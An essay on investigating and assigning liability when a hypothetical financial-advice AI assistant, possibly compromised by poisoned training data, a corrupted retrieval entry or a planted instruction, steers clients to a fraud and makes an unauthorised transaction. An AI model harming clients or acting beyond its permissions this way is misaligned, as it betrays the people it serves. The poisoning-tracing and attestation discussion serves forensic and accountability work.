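People who lose money because of an AI system may need compensation before investigators agree on an explanation, if they ever do. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Ali Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun, August 2026) uses a hypothetical case to examine how far an investigation can get. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant can look up documents in a retrieval store, read customers' past conversations and carry out transactions, subject to automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

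There are five candidate causes:

- poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune the model
- a corrupted entry in the retrieval store
- an instruction that an outsider planted in text the assistant read
- an update to the model
- weak controls on the transaction tool

Investigators should also consider that nobody attacked the assistant and that a model working as usual simply gave harmful advice.

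### What each investigator can find out

Three parties investigate, and each can reach different evidence. The model's provider has *white-box* access, which includes the model's parameters and training data. The firm has *grey-box* access, meaning the records of its own deployment but not the inside of the model. An outside regulator has *black-box* access and sees only inputs and outputs, plus whatever the others hand over. In the hypothetical case, they reach these conclusions:

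| Investigator | Evidence it can collect | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Parameters, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned examples are linked to the steering | High |
| Firm | Prompts, logs, customer histories, retrieval store, records of tool calls and policy checks | The corrupted entry alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
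| Regulator | Reported outputs and material from the firm | The assistant gave harmful advice systematically, for unknown reasons | Low |

The provider's finding depends on tracing an output back to training examples. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for models that complete code. Providers do not usually keep gradients, which record how each example changed the model during training, so the method works from the bad output instead. A language model summarises the unsafe behaviour, a similarity search selects the training examples closest to it, and a language model checks whether each one contains the same behaviour.

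Most of their tests hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones. A method that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean examples would raise 80 false alarms, four times the number of poisoned examples. The method also assumes that poisoned data caused the bad output, so finding matching examples shows that they were in the data, but not that they caused the output. A better test would be to fine-tune the model again without them and check whether the steering stops. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly advise treating such techniques as indicators, not automatic proof.

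The firm's findings leave two possibilities open. The corrupted entry may have been harmless alone but necessary for the poisoned model to cause harm. And if the policy checks ran as configured but the unauthorised transaction still went through, the configuration may have been too weak. Poisoned data could explain the bad advice while weak permissions explain the transaction, so the two harms need separate investigations.

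The regulator can study a substitute model, but cannot tell whether the problem was in the real model or in its input. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore have the firm rate even the externally observed behaviour as low confidence in its incident report. That seems too cautious, because dated transcripts are good evidence that the assistant recommended the product, even though the explanation of why it did so is weak.

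To find out how the poisoned data and the corrupted entry interacted, someone would have to run four versions of the assistant many times. A "clean" model is one fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

| Model | Entry | If only the data matter | If only the entry matters | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Corrupted | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Deployed | Removed | Harm | No harm | Harm | No harm |
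| Clean | Corrupted | No harm | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Clean | Removed | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |

The firm can remove the entry but has no clean model. The provider can make a clean model but needs a copy of the firm's retrieval store. They have to cooperate to complete the table, even though each might benefit from a result that blames the other.

### Evidence that disappears first

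Some of the evidence may be gone before anyone notices a problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds, starting with those that disappear fastest:

1. the working memory of the AI chips, including the model's activations
2. the context window, which is the full text the model processed
3. network traffic and tool calls in progress
4. the memory of the server that runs the assistant
5. logs of requests and replies
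6. the retrieval store
7. the assistant's saved memory and records of its past actions
8. the model's parameters
9. the training data and records of how the provider used them

Hidden states can be enough to recover a prompt exactly, but the next request may overwrite them, and capturing them usually requires equipment installed before the incident. The context window is also lost when the request ends unless someone has arranged to save it.

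The parameters and training data last much longer, but the provider usually holds them. The firm and clients who first notice the harm therefore often cannot get the evidence that could best explain it.

Deleting the corrupted entry would protect other clients, but it would also destroy evidence unless the firm first saved a dated copy of the store. The provider could also destroy evidence by replacing the model without keeping the old version.

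### What better records would settle

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, dated record that ties an output to the model version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. A provider could do part of this by logging a *hash* of the model with each reply. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. An investigator could then check whether the model under examination was the one that gave the advice.

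Different records would help with each candidate cause:

| Candidate cause | Record to keep | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Fine-tuning data and old model versions | Whether such examples were present, and whether removing them stops the steering |
| Corrupted entry | Dated copies of the store and the saved context window | Whether the model received the entry |
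| Planted instruction | Saved context window | Whether the model received the instruction |
| Model update | Attested version for every reply | Whether the steering began with the update |
| Weak permissions | Tool calls and results of policy checks | Which rule allowed the transaction |

The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). It also has rules for keeping those logs (Article 19) and requires providers to report serious incidents (Article 73). However, the Act does not define model version attestation, and an assistant that gives investment advice may not count as high-risk.

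If the model received both the corrupted entry and a planted instruction, investigators could not tell from even complete records which one mattered. They would have to rerun the assistant to find out, as with the leaked address. Saving the settings and random seed would help them recreate the original conditions, although hidden changes in how the provider routes requests could still affect the output.

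If either cause was enough on its own, better records would make that clearer but would not single out one cause. Logs also could not settle whether the firm should have reviewed new entries before adding them to the store, because that depends on the firm's duties.

Keeping every context window would also create a large archive of clients' financial conversations. The dispute over ChatGPT logs in The New York Times' lawsuit suggests that such records can be hard to reconcile with privacy.

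### Averaging over the possibilities

Investigators who cannot settle the cause can still calculate how much responsibility each party is likely to have. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the *degree of blame* as the average degree of responsibility across the situations that someone considers possible, weighted by their probabilities:

blame = sum of (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it)

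The degree of responsibility is 1 for a cause on which the harm depended and 1/2 for each of two causes that were both sufficient. Suppose an investigator has narrowed the case down to the provider's failure to screen its training data and the firm's failure to protect its retrieval store, and assigns these probabilities:

| What happened | Probability | Provider's responsibility | Firm's responsibility |
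|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's failure alone caused the harm | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The firm's failure alone caused the harm | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both occurred, and either was sufficient | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The degrees of blame are then

- provider: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.6
- firm: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.4

These numbers are only as reliable as the probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from the first row to the second would make the blame equal, at 0.5 each.

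New evidence can change the result much more. Suppose the provider runs the corrupted entry through a clean model, which gives honest advice. Say this result has probability 0.9 if the provider's failure alone caused the harm, but only 0.1 if the entry was sufficient. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply the three probabilities by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing by their total of 0.5 gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, so the provider's blame rises to 0.92 and the firm's falls to 0.08.

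If the clean model had recommended the fraudulent product instead, the provider's blame would have been 0.28 and the firm's 0.72. Because so much depends on the result, someone other than the provider should check the test.

Degrees of blame do not always add up to 1. If the harm in the last row of the table had required both failures, each party would have a responsibility of 1 there. The provider's blame would then be 0.7 and the firm's 0.5, for a total of 1.2. A court therefore couldn't use these numbers directly as each party's share of the damages.

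### Why this is not yet fault

The investigator's calculation uses what people learned after the harm, while Chockler and Halpern's main definition uses what the party believed before it acted, which can give a very different answer.

They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. If none of them knows which one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. After the shooting, the marksman who had live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0.

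Another of their examples is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. The drug caused the death, but relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor should have known, the degree of blame is high.

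The same applies to the provider. Suppose the provider thought, before releasing the model, that there was a 1% chance its training data would make the assistant recommend frauds. If its responsibility would be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, its degree of blame is 0.01. But if routine screening would have raised the estimate to 70%, its degree of blame relative to what it should have known is 0.7. To choose between 0.01 and 0.7, we have to decide whether the provider had a duty to do the screening, which more experiments on the model would not tell us.

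Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgments. A provider might have knowingly accepted a small risk because every other available model had a larger one. It could have the same degree of blame as a provider that ignored a safer model to save money.

People often mix judgments about causes with judgments about standards. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a more refined definition of causation that takes account of what is normal or typical, because this is known to affect what people call a cause. An investigator who names the firm's unusually loose permissions as "the cause" may already be judging that the firm should have followed common practice. It would be clearer to report separately what the permissions allowed and what a careful firm would have done.

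### When a court cannot identify the cause

Courts have ways to assign liability without settling the cause. The American rules below are examples, but they come mostly from cases of physical injury, so a client who lost only money might have to rely on contract law or financial regulation instead.

In an ordinary US negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the harm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft of an influential summary of US law, explains that courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without that conduct. The claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities that it would not have, which means showing that this is more than 50% likely.

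On the investigator's figures, the harm depended on the provider's failure with a probability of 0.5 and on the firm's with a probability of 0.3. In the remaining cases, each failure was sufficient on its own, so removing only one would not have prevented the harm. Neither probability is above 0.5, so under this test the client would lose against both companies, even though at least one of them certainly caused the harm.

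Section 27 of the Restatement covers multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts alone would have caused the physical harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm", as quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022). Under this rule, the probability that the provider's failure was a cause is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability that the firm's was a cause is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The client could now win against the provider, but not against the firm.

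Sebok (2024) reads section 27 of the Restatement to mean that two wrongful acts, each sufficient to cause the harm, amount to a completed tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). A sufficient innocent cause does not excuse a wrongful one. Sebok explains in *Damages* that a later part of the Restatement covers who pays how much, and makes both wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages.

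The Restatement is not itself law, and courts decide whether to follow it. Some courts have asked whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) found that test unnecessarily confusing and abandoned it, even for cases with multiple sufficient causes. It adopted the but-for test for most cases.

The words "at the same time" in section 27 could matter in the assistant's case. If the poisoned model persuaded a client to buy before the corrupted entry reached the store, the entry cannot have caused that purchase. Dated logs would show whether the purchase came first.

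A client also has to prove that the advice made a difference, because some people would have bought the product anyway. US courts face a similar problem with toxic substances. According to the American Law Institute's draft, they generally let a jury find that a substance caused a person's disease if exposure more than doubles its rate. Suppose 2 in 1,000 clients bought the product before the steering began and 6 in 1,000 afterwards. If nothing else changed, the probability that the steering caused a particular client's purchase is

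(6 − 2)/6 = 67%

With 3 in 1,000 afterwards, it would be only 33%.

### Two hunters and one injury

Sometimes only one of several wrongdoers caused the harm, and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two quail hunters fired towards a third from 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet could have come from only one of the two guns.

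The court held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that he had not caused it. Both had been negligent, and both might escape liability if the victim had to identify which gun caused the injury. The court left them to divide the cost between themselves.

The American Law Institute's draft makes this a general rule. The burden of proof shifts to the defendants if the claimant sues all the parties involved and proves that each acted wrongfully and exposed the claimant to a risk of harm, and that at least one of them caused the harm. The claimant must also have no reasonable way to prove which one did.

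The assistant's clients could benefit from a rule like this, since the provider and the firm hold nearly all the evidence. The court in *Summers* relied on an earlier case with the same imbalance, in which a patient injured while unconscious during an operation could not identify who was responsible.

However, the clients would have to prove that both companies were negligent. If the firm took reasonable care of its retrieval store, showing that the store might have caused the harm would not be enough. The clients could also have a problem if an instruction planted by an unknown attacker might have caused the harm without negligence by either company, because they would not have sued everyone who may be responsible.

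### Presumptions in EU product law

EU law will soon make it easier to prove some claims about defective software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without requiring proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.)

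The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 10, a court must presume the causal link if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

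A court must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. According to the Directive's introductory recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a product that lacks legally required logging should count as breaking safety requirements, which can also lead to a presumption of defect. A company therefore can't rely on missing logs to defeat a claim. Defendants may rebut all these presumptions.

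The Directive also reduces the need to identify which part of a product failed. A firm that puts its own name on an assistant counts as its manufacturer and is liable for defective components integrated under its control. The model's provider is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. When both are liable, the claimant can seek the full amount from either. An attacker's involvement does not reduce what they owe, and a manufacturer is still liable if the defect arrived in a software update that it controlled.

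Even so, the Directive would probably not help the clients in this case. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and its recitals exclude purely economic loss. A client whose tax records the assistant deleted might have a claim under it, but one who only lost money would have to rely on other laws.

### Paying for harm that someone else caused

All these rules can make a company pay for harm it did not cause. This objection is strongest against *market-share liability*, which the Supreme Court of California introduced in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a drug called DES. Pregnant women took DES to prevent miscarriage, and it could cause cancer in their daughters many years later. About 200 companies had made it from the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not find out which one had made the DES her mother took.

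*Summers* did not apply, because she had not sued all the companies that might have been responsible. The court let her case go ahead as long as she sued companies with a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born.

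Justice Richardson objected in a dissent that a company could have to pay even when it was much more likely than not to have played no role in the injury. He also argued that companies within reach of California's courts would pay for those that were not, and that the rule treated wealth as a reason for liability.

The majority replied that each company's payments would roughly match the harm done by its own products. Suppose 1,000 women each suffered harm worth $1 million, and one company made 10% of the drug. It probably caused about 100 of the injuries, worth $100 million. If it pays 10% of each woman's damages, it also pays $100 million in total. In any one case there is a 90% chance that the company pays for harm that another company caused, but across all the cases it pays about the right amount.

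This is a good reply for a product that injured many people, if most of them sue and the market shares are accurate. It is much weaker for a single unauthorised transaction. If a court divided the loss 60 to 40 by degree of blame, but the provider's failure was in fact the only cause, the firm would pay 40% of a loss it did not cause. Later cases would balance this out only if similar incidents were common and the probabilities were right on average.

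The court in *Sindell* also gave a reason that does apply to a single case: when the choice is between an innocent victim and negligent defendants, the defendants should bear the cost. That supports making the firm pay if it was careless with its retrieval store, even if the carelessness may not have caused the harm, but it doesn't support making a careful firm pay. A careful firm can still be liable under the EU's Directive, which doesn't require negligence, but the claimant must prove a defect or meet the conditions for presuming one.
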